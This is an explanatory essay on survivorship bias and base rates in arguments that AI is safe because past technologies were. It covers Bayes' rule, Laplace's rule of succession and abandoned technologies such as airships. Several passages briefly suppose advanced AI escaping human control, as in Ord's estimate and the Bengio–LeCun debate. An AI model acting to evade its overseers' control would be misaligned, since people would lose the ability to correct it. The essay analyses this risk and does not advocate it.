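# Survivorship bias in historical base rates used to argue that new technologies are safe

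## The argument from the safe record of past technologies

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. People who doubt this often reply that earlier generations also feared new technologies, that none of those technologies caused a global catastrophe, and that AI will most likely turn out the same way. Critics suspect that this reply suffers from survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that passed a selection as typical of all the cases that entered it. People abandon technologies that go badly and then forget them, and nobody would be left to record human extinction.

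How far that suspicion is justified is largely a statistical question. Economists have studied a similar question for decades in the records of investment funds and stock markets. They have found that survivorship bias greatly inflates the results in some records, while others need no correction.

### What the skeptics say

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He says that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagious belief that the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He cites electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper scares about inventions. He later discusses fire and the myth of Prometheus, and complains that such stories ignore "the far greater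 upside of most – all? – new technologies".

Andreessen uses history to argue that people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. He does not claim that history proves AI safe, and he grants that many technologies "have led to bad outcomes" and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. He argues separately against the idea that AI could cause extinction, which he calls a "category error" on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own.

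Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Meta, made the same argument in a public debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat; LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it, and Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended it. LeCun listed old false alarms: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and people once worried that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h. When Bengio objected that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

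LeCun gave a better argument than this list in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded just before the debate. He said that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". He pointed out that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one yet, but engineers later put enormous resources into the problem, and people now fly without worrying. He also argued that buyers do not want dangerous machines, so only people with bad intentions have a reason to build them. If safe AI proves impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it". This argument is better because a run of good outcomes might be luck, whereas LeCun describes a process that causes them and that he expects to keep working.

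Writers were still regularly making the argument in the autumn of 2026. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called history "a helpful guide" to times that can feel unprecedented and concluded from it that technology makes lives better. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, wrote that an overblown existential panic comes with any new technology, and recalled that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control.

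In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) reviews a century of failed predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving toward a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller argues that when the Cold War ended, alarm shifted to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now to AI.

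### Technologies and warnings

There are two arguments here, and their defenders often slide from one to the other within a paragraph. One of them counts technologies. At full strength, with LeCun's engineering point built in, it goes like this:

1. People have developed a great many powerful technologies.
2. None of them has caused an existential catastrophe.
3. This is no accident: builders test, repair and redesign, and they give up on what they cannot make safe.
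4. AI is a technology that people build in the same way, and nobody has shown that it differs from the others in a respect that matters.
5. So a forecast about AI should start from a very low probability of existential catastrophe, and only strong evidence specific to AI should raise it.

The other argument counts warnings:

1. Nearly every important technology has drawn warnings of disaster.
2. Nearly all of those warnings were wrong.
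3. Today's warnings about AI are of the same kind.
4. So today's warnings about AI are probably wrong.

Schlott makes the argument from technologies, as does LeCun in the turbojet half of his case. Kitson and Mueller make the argument from warnings, as does LeCun in his remarks about Socrates and trains. Andreessen makes both. Mueller's examples are mostly forecasts of war, so much of his list involves no new technology. The items share only that somebody predicted the end and it did not come.

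The two arguments use rates with different denominators. One rate is the share of technologies that end in disaster, and the other is the share of warnings that come true. The two rates need not be close. The table below describes an invented world with a hundred technologies, four of which ended in a large disaster.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts gave a serious warning | 3 | 6 | 9 |
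| Experts gave no serious warning | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

In this imagined world, 4 in 100 technologies cause disasters, but 3 of the 9 warnings came true. Someone living there could truthfully say that technology has a good record and that most warnings are wrong, but would still be reckless to ignore a warning.

The share of warnings that came true can also understate the share of technologies that did serious harm. Suppose ten technologies each draw twenty warnings, and five of the technologies go on to do serious harm, each in a way that exactly one of its warnings had described. Then only 5 of the 200 warnings came true, or 2.5%, but half of the technologies did serious harm. Trains are a mild real example. The fear of suffocation was absurd, but trains still killed people in collisions and derailments.

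Warnings are also harder to score than technologies. Mueller notes that some of the current alarm is about a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade, and jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, the alarmists can claim to have been 90 percent right. The alarmists would have a point. If 10 percent is the correct figure, nothing happens nine times out of ten, so a quiet decade would count only slightly against it. People also sometimes act on warnings. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If that is right, some of the warnings that now look foolish may have helped to bring about the restraint, and it would be a mistake to count those as false alarms. Neither difficulty excuses Morgenthau's warning, because he said that nothing could be done.

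### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The argument from the safe record of past technologies uses a base rate as the starting point of a forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. If nobody has any evidence on whether a certain drug cures cancer, the sensible guess is that it does not, because most things do not cure cancer. The reference class is everything that might be tried against cancer, and the base rate is the tiny share that works.

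Forecasters like to start from the base rate because the details of a single case are so persuasive. A person who thinks hard about one drug, building project or technology will find a story about how it must go, and the story will leave out whatever that person failed to think of. The base rate already includes whatever went wrong in past cases, foreseen or not. Forecasters then adjust their estimate as evidence about the particular case comes in.

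Every case belongs to many reference classes, which can give very different base rates. Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had compared AI to fire and the printing press and argued that nobody can foresee where such changes lead. To make Cowen's position as strong as he could, Alexander supplied a base rate for it. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. He then offered a competing base rate of about 100%, on the grounds that a sapient species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. The paleontology is rough, but this doesn't affect the point that two people can choose reasonable-sounding classes for the same technology and start from opposite estimates. Alexander reports that a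 group of online writers calls this "reference class tennis" and recommends not playing.

That recommendation goes too far if it means giving up on base rates. Alexander says that people should usually use them, and he criticizes Cowen for giving no reason to prefer one reference class to another. Such a reason has to appear in premise 4 of the argument from technologies. Readers will accept technologies as the reference class if they think AI resembles turbojets in the relevant respects, but not if they are struck by the prospect of machines more capable than their makers.

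Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence about the case at hand. It is simplest when stated in odds. A probability of 4% is the same as odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if disaster lay ahead, divided by its probability if no disaster lay ahead.

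In the invented table, 4 technologies ended in disaster and 96 did not, so the odds of disaster for a new technology are 1 to 24 before anyone has commented on it. Experts had given serious warnings about 3 of the 4 that ended in disaster (75%) and 6 of the 96 that did not (6.25%), so the likelihood ratio is 75 divided by 6.25, or 12. If experts give a serious warning about the new technology, its odds of disaster rise to 12 to 24, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. The first row of the table gives the same answer directly, since 3 of the 9 technologies that drew a warning ended in disaster.

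The two skeptical arguments concern different terms of this multiplication. The record of past technologies bears on the prior odds, while the record of past warnings bears on the likelihood ratio, which is how much a warning should change those odds.

The skeptics tend to overlook that a history of indiscriminate panic can, at most, make a warning uninformative and return the forecaster to the base rate. If Andreessen is right that every technology that matters sets off a panic, then all 4 disastrous technologies and all 96 harmless ones in the invented world would draw warnings. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds of disaster after a warning would be 1 to 24, the same as before it. A warning could lower those odds only if harmless technologies were more likely than dangerous ones to attract warnings, and none of these writers argues that they are. So even if the argument from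 warnings is entirely correct, all the reassurance comes from the base rate for technologies.

It also matters which warnings are counted. Andreessen acknowledges that some of the people frightened of AI are "actual innovators of the technology". He explains their dramatic remorse as a way of claiming importance and tells readers to watch what such people do rather than what they say, citing Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb as a precedent. That may be a fair account of some of them. But warnings from people who built a technology are a much smaller class than newspaper scares about electric light. The likelihood ratio in the smaller class could be quite different, and the clippings in the Pessimists Archive don't help estimate it.

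If the starting odds are exactly zero, no evidence can raise them, because zero times anything is zero. A forecast should be able to respond to evidence, and premise 5, which allows for strong evidence, rules out starting odds of zero. "None so far" must therefore be converted to a small number above zero before it enters the calculation.

### The returning bombers

All of this takes the count of past cases at face value. The standard illustration of why that can be a mistake comes from the Second World War. Bombers came back from their missions with many holes in some parts and few in others, and the obvious conclusion was to put armor where the holes were.

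An example with invented numbers shows why this is wrong. Suppose enemy fire hits 100 planes once each in the engine and another 100 once each in the fuselage. The engine hits bring down 60 planes, and the fuselage hits bring down 5. Mechanics inspecting the planes that return will count 40 holes in engines and 95 in fuselages. Engines seem to be hit less often only because most of the planes hit there never returned, so the armor should go on the engines.

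Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, turned this reasoning into a method. In a series of wartime memoranda, he showed how to estimate the vulnerability of each part of an aircraft from the damage to the planes that returned, and he proposed that his results could guide where to place armor. His great advantage was that the air force knew how many planes had taken off, so the missing ones could be counted even though their damage could not be measured.

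The objection to the argument from the safe record is that its examples are all survivors, like the bombers that returned from their missions. Writing, printing, trains, electric light, radio and computers are all technologies that people kept. They make good examples because everyone still uses them and finds the old fears funny. A technology that people dropped because it was dangerous comes to mind less easily, and it doesn't help anyone show that the worriers were wrong. Some critics go further and charge that the argument begs the question.

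LeCun himself described the filter in the interview with The Hub. He recalled that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and that the US government funded a large nuclear rocket project called Orion. He said these ideas held enormous promise but came to a stop because having nuclear energy "going around everywhere" was too dangerous. He added that people had decided not to deploy many other promising technologies for safety reasons. None of these technologies appears in Andreessen's list of electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet.

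The record of warnings is filtered as well. In his published annotations to Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. An archive of mistaken pessimism cannot show how often pessimists were right. It also leaves out the opposite error, misplaced confidence. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, a reply to LeCun after the debate, cited experts who had been sure their products were safe until people died. The second row of the invented table represents such cases with the one disaster that no expert foresaw, which a collection of failed warnings would leave out.

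The usual examples are not a fair sample, so the objection is sound to that extent. But it does not follow that the true rate of existential catastrophe is higher than zero in a hundred, or that anyone knows whether the error makes the rate look too high or too low. Putting the nuclear car back on the list adds one technology and no existential catastrophes, because no forgotten invention ended the human race. The missing cases may change the picture a good deal for lesser harms, since some abandoned technologies killed people before their makers gave up on them. If an existential catastrophe is missing from the record, it is because no one would have survived to look for it, which is a different selection effect from the one that removed the nuclear car.

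The dispute then comes down to a few questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how low a probability of existential catastrophe an unfiltered list of a hundred technologies that never caused one could support for a new technology that may not be much like them. Another is what is missing from the list and why. Designers who stop in time, a public that gives up on a product after it has killed people, and an extinction without witnesses would each distort the count in a different way and by a different amount.

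The hardest question is whether the filter calls for a correction at all. LeCun could reply that dropping dangerous technologies is how people stay safe, that AI will have to pass through the same filter, and that the technologies that survived it are therefore the right comparison. This is a good reply if the filter acts in time, and LeCun thinks it will. He told The Hub that engineers will begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, in a closed environment where they can switch them off, and improve them step by step. He still held this view in February 2026, when he said at a summit in India that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). Tegmark and Bengio are less sure that people will get the chance to stop. The makers of the turbojet and the other technologies in the record had a second try. AI is comparable to those technologies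 only if its first serious failure is small enough to learn from, and it might not be.

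## How much a record without catastrophes can show

Suppose the list of past technologies is complete, with no failures missing, and contains n technologies and no existential catastrophes. Dividing catastrophes by technologies gives a risk of zero, but a forecast needs a small positive number instead. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well for every patient so far, and many of the useful statistical methods come from medicine.

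### The highest risk that fits a clean record

In the 1990s some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, showed how little a short series of this kind proves. Suppose that every case carries the same risk p and that the cases are independent. (Technologies obviously differ in risk, and a hierarchical model can allow for that, but equal risks keep the arithmetic clear.) One case passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all n cases do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

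(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five clean cases give a bound of 45%, ten give 26%, twenty give 14% and a hundred give 3%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Eypasch and colleagues credit this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, and recommend it when n is above 30.

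They applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. They added that a high bound from a small series means the surgeons have learned less about the operation, not that it is more dangerous.

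At 95% confidence, Scott Alexander's record of a hundred major inventions without a catastrophe is compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 34 for each new one. That is weak reassurance when the outcome is extinction, even before accounting for survivorship bias.

The bound is a poor forecast, though, because it is close to the worst case that fits the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how it can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious bound had made the disorder look less likely.

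With technologies, the error goes the other way. Using the likelihood ratio of 12 from the invented table of expert warnings, a serious warning raises the probability of disaster to 27% if we start from the 3% bound, but to 11% if we start from 1 in 102, the estimate that the best-known formula gives for a hundred cases without a disaster.

### Laplace's estimate and its rival

That formula is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After n clean cases, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The estimate is the average of p under those weights:

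∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains the result. An easy way to remember it is to add two imaginary cases to the real ones, one with a catastrophe and one without, which gives one catastrophe in n + 2 cases.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting distribution, which puts more weight on risks near 0 and near 1. Using it has the same effect as adding half an imaginary catastrophe and half a safe case to the record, so the estimated risk after n safe cases and no catastrophes is 0.5/(n + 1).

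| Clean cases (n) | 95% upper bound | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The two estimates differ by six percentage points with five cases and by half a point with a hundred. But the ratio between them grows toward two as the clean record gets longer, because the imaginary half or whole catastrophe is the only one in the count.

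Statisticians offer both starting distributions as ways to express ignorance, and Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, ask why two statements of ignorance should lead to different answers from the same data. Winkler and colleagues found that the upper end of the range is also very sensitive to the choice of starting distribution. After ten clean cases, respectable "ignorance" distributions put the 95% point anywhere from almost zero to 24%. Some statisticians avoid starting distributions altogether. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, recommend an estimate of 2/(5n) after n clean cases, which minimizes the largest expected error. For a hundred cases this is 0.4%, close to the Jeffreys estimate.

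### Which technologies to count

All of these estimates are roughly a constant divided by n. The choice of list therefore usually matters much more than the choice of formula. Switching from Laplace to Jeffreys changes the estimate by a factor of two at most, while going from a list of ten technologies to a list of ten thousand changes it by a factor of several hundred or more.

*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. White balls are relatively harmless technologies, a black ball is one that causes human extinction, and nobody has drawn a black ball yet. The estimated risk depends on n, the number of balls drawn so far, and so on which technologies count as balls. If zip fasteners and ballpoint pens count, n is in the thousands and the estimated risk is tiny. If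 only technologies that could have killed a large share of humanity count, the list might contain nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, fossil fuels and a few more, and n is perhaps five.

The argument for counting only technologies that could have caused a global catastrophe is that the others were certain to have clean records. A zip fastener could not have ended the world, so its record is no evidence about the risk from technologies that could. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inventions could have caused a global catastrophe and that all 10 turned out well. Applying Laplace's rule to those 10 puts the risk from another such technology at 1 in 12, and the other 990 inventions don't change that estimate.

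They do help show how rare capable technologies are. An invention picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being capable, so its risk is 1/100 × 1/12, or 1 in 1,200. Applying Laplace's rule directly to all 1,000 inventions gives a similar figure, 1 in 1,002. But for an invention already known to be capable, the estimate from the short list is more than 80 times the estimate from the long list.

Skeptics such as Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun deny that AI belongs on the short list of dangerous technologies, so anyone who starts by putting it there has assumed much of what is in dispute. The rule for inclusion is also hard to apply. Nobody has ever observed a technology killing most of humanity, so whether one "could have killed a large share of humanity" is a judgment about what might have happened, and people who worry about technology will judge differently from people who don't. The list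 might also include only technologies that still look dangerous after engineers have worked on them, which would leave out the successes of safety engineering that LeCun relies on.

These are good objections to treating 1 in 12 as an established base rate for AI. They are weaker as a defense of the long list, which itself assumes that AI is no more likely than a zip fastener to be capable of catastrophe. It seems fairer to choose the class by features that people could check before they knew the outcome, such as whether a technology can act on the whole world at once, and to give some weight to each plausible class when those features are unclear. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with ordinary inventions and 10% sure that it belongs with those capable of catastrophe gets 0.9 × 1/1,002 + 0.1 × 1/12, or about 0.9%, and nine-tenths of that figure comes from the 10% chance.

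Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue in *Probing the improbable* that an expert's calculation of a very small risk is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If the chance that the argument is flawed is much larger than the calculated risk, most of the real risk may come from cases where it is flawed. The same applies to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 drawn from a long list of inventions.

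### Technologies or years

Counting technologies treats each one as a single trial that ends once the technology exists. That suits a danger that comes with the first test, but a nuclear arsenal is dangerous in every year that it exists. Counted as one technology, nuclear weapons provide a single case without a catastrophe, which supports almost no conclusion. Counting the years of exposure from 1945 to 2026 instead gives 81 such cases and an upper bound of 3.6% a year. The nuclear record alone therefore cannot rule out an annual risk that, if it stayed constant for a century, would make catastrophe about 98% likely.

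Years bring a difficulty of their own, because a year is an arbitrary unit. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. The data are the same, but the second seismologist has started from a much higher expectation of earthquakes per decade without noticing. (The 95% bound does not have this defect. Slicing years into months leaves the bound for a whole century unchanged.)

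Sevilla and Erdil correct Laplace's rule by making the time intervals infinitely short. After T years without a catastrophe, the chance that the next t years will also pass without one is 1/(1 + t/T). For nuclear weapons, this gives an 11% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next ten years, which almost nobody would believe. They warn that their version still includes an imaginary event and gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait before a real one.

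Humanity as a whole has the longest clean record. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that natural extinction risk is below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century (the rule of three gives a looser limit of 3 in 2,000). Leaving aside whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence, the argument works because people are no more exposed to asteroids than their ancestors were.

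The record of those 2,000 centuries cannot show that a technology is safe if the technology did not exist then. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014), a brief that Ord helped to write, notes that the first atomic bomb was a thousand times more destructive than other weapons, and that hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more destructive again. The United States bombed Hiroshima six years after Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt. A record of wars up to 1939 with no catastrophes would have been almost no evidence about the danger of wars fought with such weapons.

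### Better starting points for events that have never happened

Even with the right cases and the right unit, the rule of succession puts the risk at 50% before the first case, as does Jeffreys' version. Someone who applied the original rule to technologies at the dawn of agriculture would have given the first major invention an even chance of ending humanity, and humanity only a 1 in 101 chance of surviving the first hundred. Because the rule makes the actual past so unlikely, it is a doubtful guide to the future.

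The rule can also produce nonsense when people know anything about the subject. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats a standard example in which the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. Laplace calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that the number would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons. LeCun tries to supply that kind of understanding for technology by explaining how engineers make machines safe. If he is right, the skeptics can justify a lower estimate of the risk than the count alone gives.

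The estimated risk also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. *A Natural Law of Succession* reports that Laplace's rule has been widely criticized for giving both too much and too little probability to new events. In its general form, the rule adds one imaginary case for each possible outcome. With "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as the outcomes, a hundred cases without a catastrophe give an estimated risk of 1 in 102. If someone splits catastrophe into extinction, permanent tyranny and irreversible collapse, the same record gives a total risk of 3 in 104.

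The biologist J. B. S. Haldane noticed a fault that should interest skeptics more, which is that Laplace's starting distribution gives no probability to the hypothesis that the event can never happen, however long the clean record grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes his alternative, which gives that hypothesis a 50% chance at the start. After n clean cases, the chance of an exception next time is 1/(n + 2)², so a hundred safe technologies reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,400. To use this figure, a skeptic would have to believe, before looking at the record, that there was a 50% chance that no technology could ever end humanity or that builders would always stop in time, which is hard to accept given hydrogen bombs. With a starting chance of 10%, the risk after a hundred cases is about 1 in 1,250, still far below Laplace's 1 in 102.

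Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what is already known instead of searching for a neutral starting point. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The old agent was known to cause one in 0.15% of patients. Laplace's rule puts the new agent's risk at 0.59%, about four times that of the old one. If doctors instead begin by expecting about the same risk as before, with a modest allowance for surprise, their estimate falls to 0.02% after the 167 patients.

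Davidson's "semi-informative priors" apply the same idea to events without such a close predecessor. Writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he wanted to forecast when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of the event in the first case, which he estimated from loosely similar developments. If that probability is 1/N and the starting distribution contains one imaginary event, the estimate after n cases without the event is 1/(N + n). Applied to catastrophes, the formula gives these results:

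| Risk before looking at the record | After 5 clean cases | After 100 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 7 | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,005 | 1 in 1,100 |

Someone who initially put the risk of catastrophe from a new technology at 1 in 1,000 learns almost nothing from a hundred safe technologies. They may well be right to be calm about the next one, but the record isn't the reason they are calm. Someone who started at 1 in 10 and counts only the five dangerous technologies has little reason to relax.

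The first-trial probability therefore needs a defense, and Davidson acknowledges that his own is weak. He put the probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year of research, and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. His results also depended on the unit of exposure. His central estimate for artificial general intelligence by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using years of researchers' work, and 15% using growth in computing power. Davidson could at least consult a history of ambitious technologies that people eventually built, but there is no history of existential catastrophes from which to estimate how often a first trial ends in one.

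Ord avoids this problem by estimating the probability of each step that would lead to the event. In the 2020 interview, he estimated about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying these gives 10%. Both estimates are judgments, and a skeptic can reject either, but they show where a clean record could be relevant. The safety of turbojets is not evidence about whether anyone will build such a system, and it is relevant to the 20% only if engineers can make that system safe in the way they made turbojets safe.

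## How failed technologies drop out of the list of examples

If twenty technologies have caused no catastrophe, the risk is below 14%, and if a hundred have caused none, it is below 3%, but only if the list is complete or a fair sample. The skeptics' lists are neither complete nor fair samples. Technologies are missing from them for several reasons, some of which raise the risk estimate while others lower it.

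### Technologies that people gave up

Passenger airships are the usual example. According to a reader's comment under Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias*, accidents had destroyed 12 of the 19 Zeppelins built by 1913. In 1937 the *Hindenburg*, a hydrogen-filled German airship, caught fire while landing in New Jersey. The fire killed 36 people, and passenger travel by airship largely ended after it.

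People who list the technologies of everyday life don't think of airships. Adding airships to the list raises the estimated rate of serious accidents but slightly lowers the estimated rate of existential catastrophe, because airships never caused one. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated risk of existential catastrophe from the next technology is 1 in 22 after twenty technologies that caused none, and 1 in 23 after twenty-one.

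Accidents may not have been the only reason airships disappeared. Airships had better range and comfort than planes until the end of the 1930s, but planes made their first non-stop commercial flight across the Atlantic in 1939. They would probably have taken over the route even if the *Hindenburg* had landed safely.

Other technologies never got far enough to have an accident. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that people leave many inventions unused, or use them less than they could, because of safety concerns, cultural taboos or chance. The nuclear-powered car that Yann LeCun mentioned is one of these, and because it has no outcome, it is neither a success nor a failure.

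Drug researchers have the same gap in their data. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) discusses computer models that learn to predict toxicity from compounds that chemists chose to make and test. Chemists set aside many others because they looked dangerous, and so never found out how toxic they were. Dunn and Beltran call this gap "a blind spot, not a safe zone", but they warn against assuming that the missing compounds were toxic. Chemists also drop compounds for being too weak, too hard to make or unprofitable. Similarly, nuclear cars might have caused a disaster if they had reached the roads, but nobody can say how much that possibility should raise the estimate of risk.

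### Products that sold for decades before anyone banned them

Some harmful technologies sold well for a long time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report on hazards that governments were slow to act on, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but manufacturers went on selling it for most of the following century. Leaded petrol, which has a chapter in the report's second volume (2013), was on sale from the 1920s and damaged children's brains. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies before its makers withdrew it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer.

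A list of technologies that people use and like today will leave out all four, which makes technology look safer than it has been. Someone compiling the list in 1950 would have made a different mistake by counting asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs as successes. Today's lists probably contain a few such products too, and nobody knows which ones. This mistake also makes the estimated rate of serious harm too low.

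A technology can cause serious harm and still stay on the list. Traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year, yet Marc Andreessen includes cars in his list of moral panics. People abandon technologies when they think the harm outweighs the benefit, and they keep some very dangerous ones.

### Warnings that people heeded

The first clear warning about CFCs came in 1974, and governments acted on it in 1987 by agreeing to phase them out. A 1994 book on environmental scares nevertheless presented the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner re-examined the case and classified it as a real risk.

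The warning about recombinant DNA is harder to classify. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules. No engineered epidemic followed. Perhaps the rules prevented one, or perhaps there was never much danger. The US authorities relaxed their rules within a few years as experiments went ahead without harm, which favors the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

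*Doomsaying about new technology helps make it better* (Markey-Towler, 2018) treats such alarms as a normal part of the long and often bitter debates in which societies work out rules for new inventions. If that is right, the clean record of gene splicing is a fair guide to what happens when people worry about a technology and take precautions, but not to what happens when they don't. Anyone who cites that record as a reason to ignore a warning needs the disaster rate among technologies for which people ignored warnings, and gene splicing isn't one of them.

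### Collections of false alarms

Andreessen wrote that the history gathered by the Pessimists Archive makes the pattern of technology panics "vividly clear", and Pessimists Archive now quotes this as an endorsement. The website's stated purpose is to educate people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and Pessimists Archive calls looking back at old fears the best antidote to new ones. Quillette's *The fallacy of techno optimism* (2019) describes its podcast as a catalogue of unjustified fears: that the telephone would degrade social life, that bicycles would make people ill, and that novels would corrupt the young. Such a collection would contain few correct warnings even if most warnings had been correct. (None of these three fears was about human extinction, either.)

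The archive's article on airships shows how much depends on the way the compiler classifies a clipping. In 1908 the *Manchester Guardian* could see no practical use for a heavier-than-air flying machine, and the archive presents this as undue pessimism about planes. But the newspaper was comparing planes with airships, and it commended the British, French and German governments for working on airships. The archive itself remarks that the newspaper did not mention the flammable gas. The clipping could equally be used as an example of misplaced confidence in airships.

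The European Environment Agency's collection has the opposite bias. Every case study in the 2001 volume concerned a hazard that governments had failed to act on despite early warnings. Hansen and Tickner report that the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The second volume still consists mostly of missed warnings, as the agency acknowledges in its introduction. A reader who knew only these books would think that warnings nearly always come true.

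### How much to correct the odds

All these filters on a list of examples fit one formula. Let s0 be the chance that a failure gets onto the list, and s1 the chance that a success does. Suppose that 100 technologies out of 1,000 failed, so that the true odds of failure are 1 to 9. If failures have a 10% chance of appearing on the list and successes have a 50% chance, the list will contain about 10 failures and 450 successes. The listed odds are 1 to 45, which is five times too low because successes are five times as likely to appear. To undo the filter, multiply by that ratio:

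true odds of failure = listed odds of failure × s1/s0

If a list has twenty technologies and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14%, or odds of about 0.16 to 1. If failures are five times less likely to be listed than successes, the odds become 0.81 to 1, and the upper bound rises to 45%.

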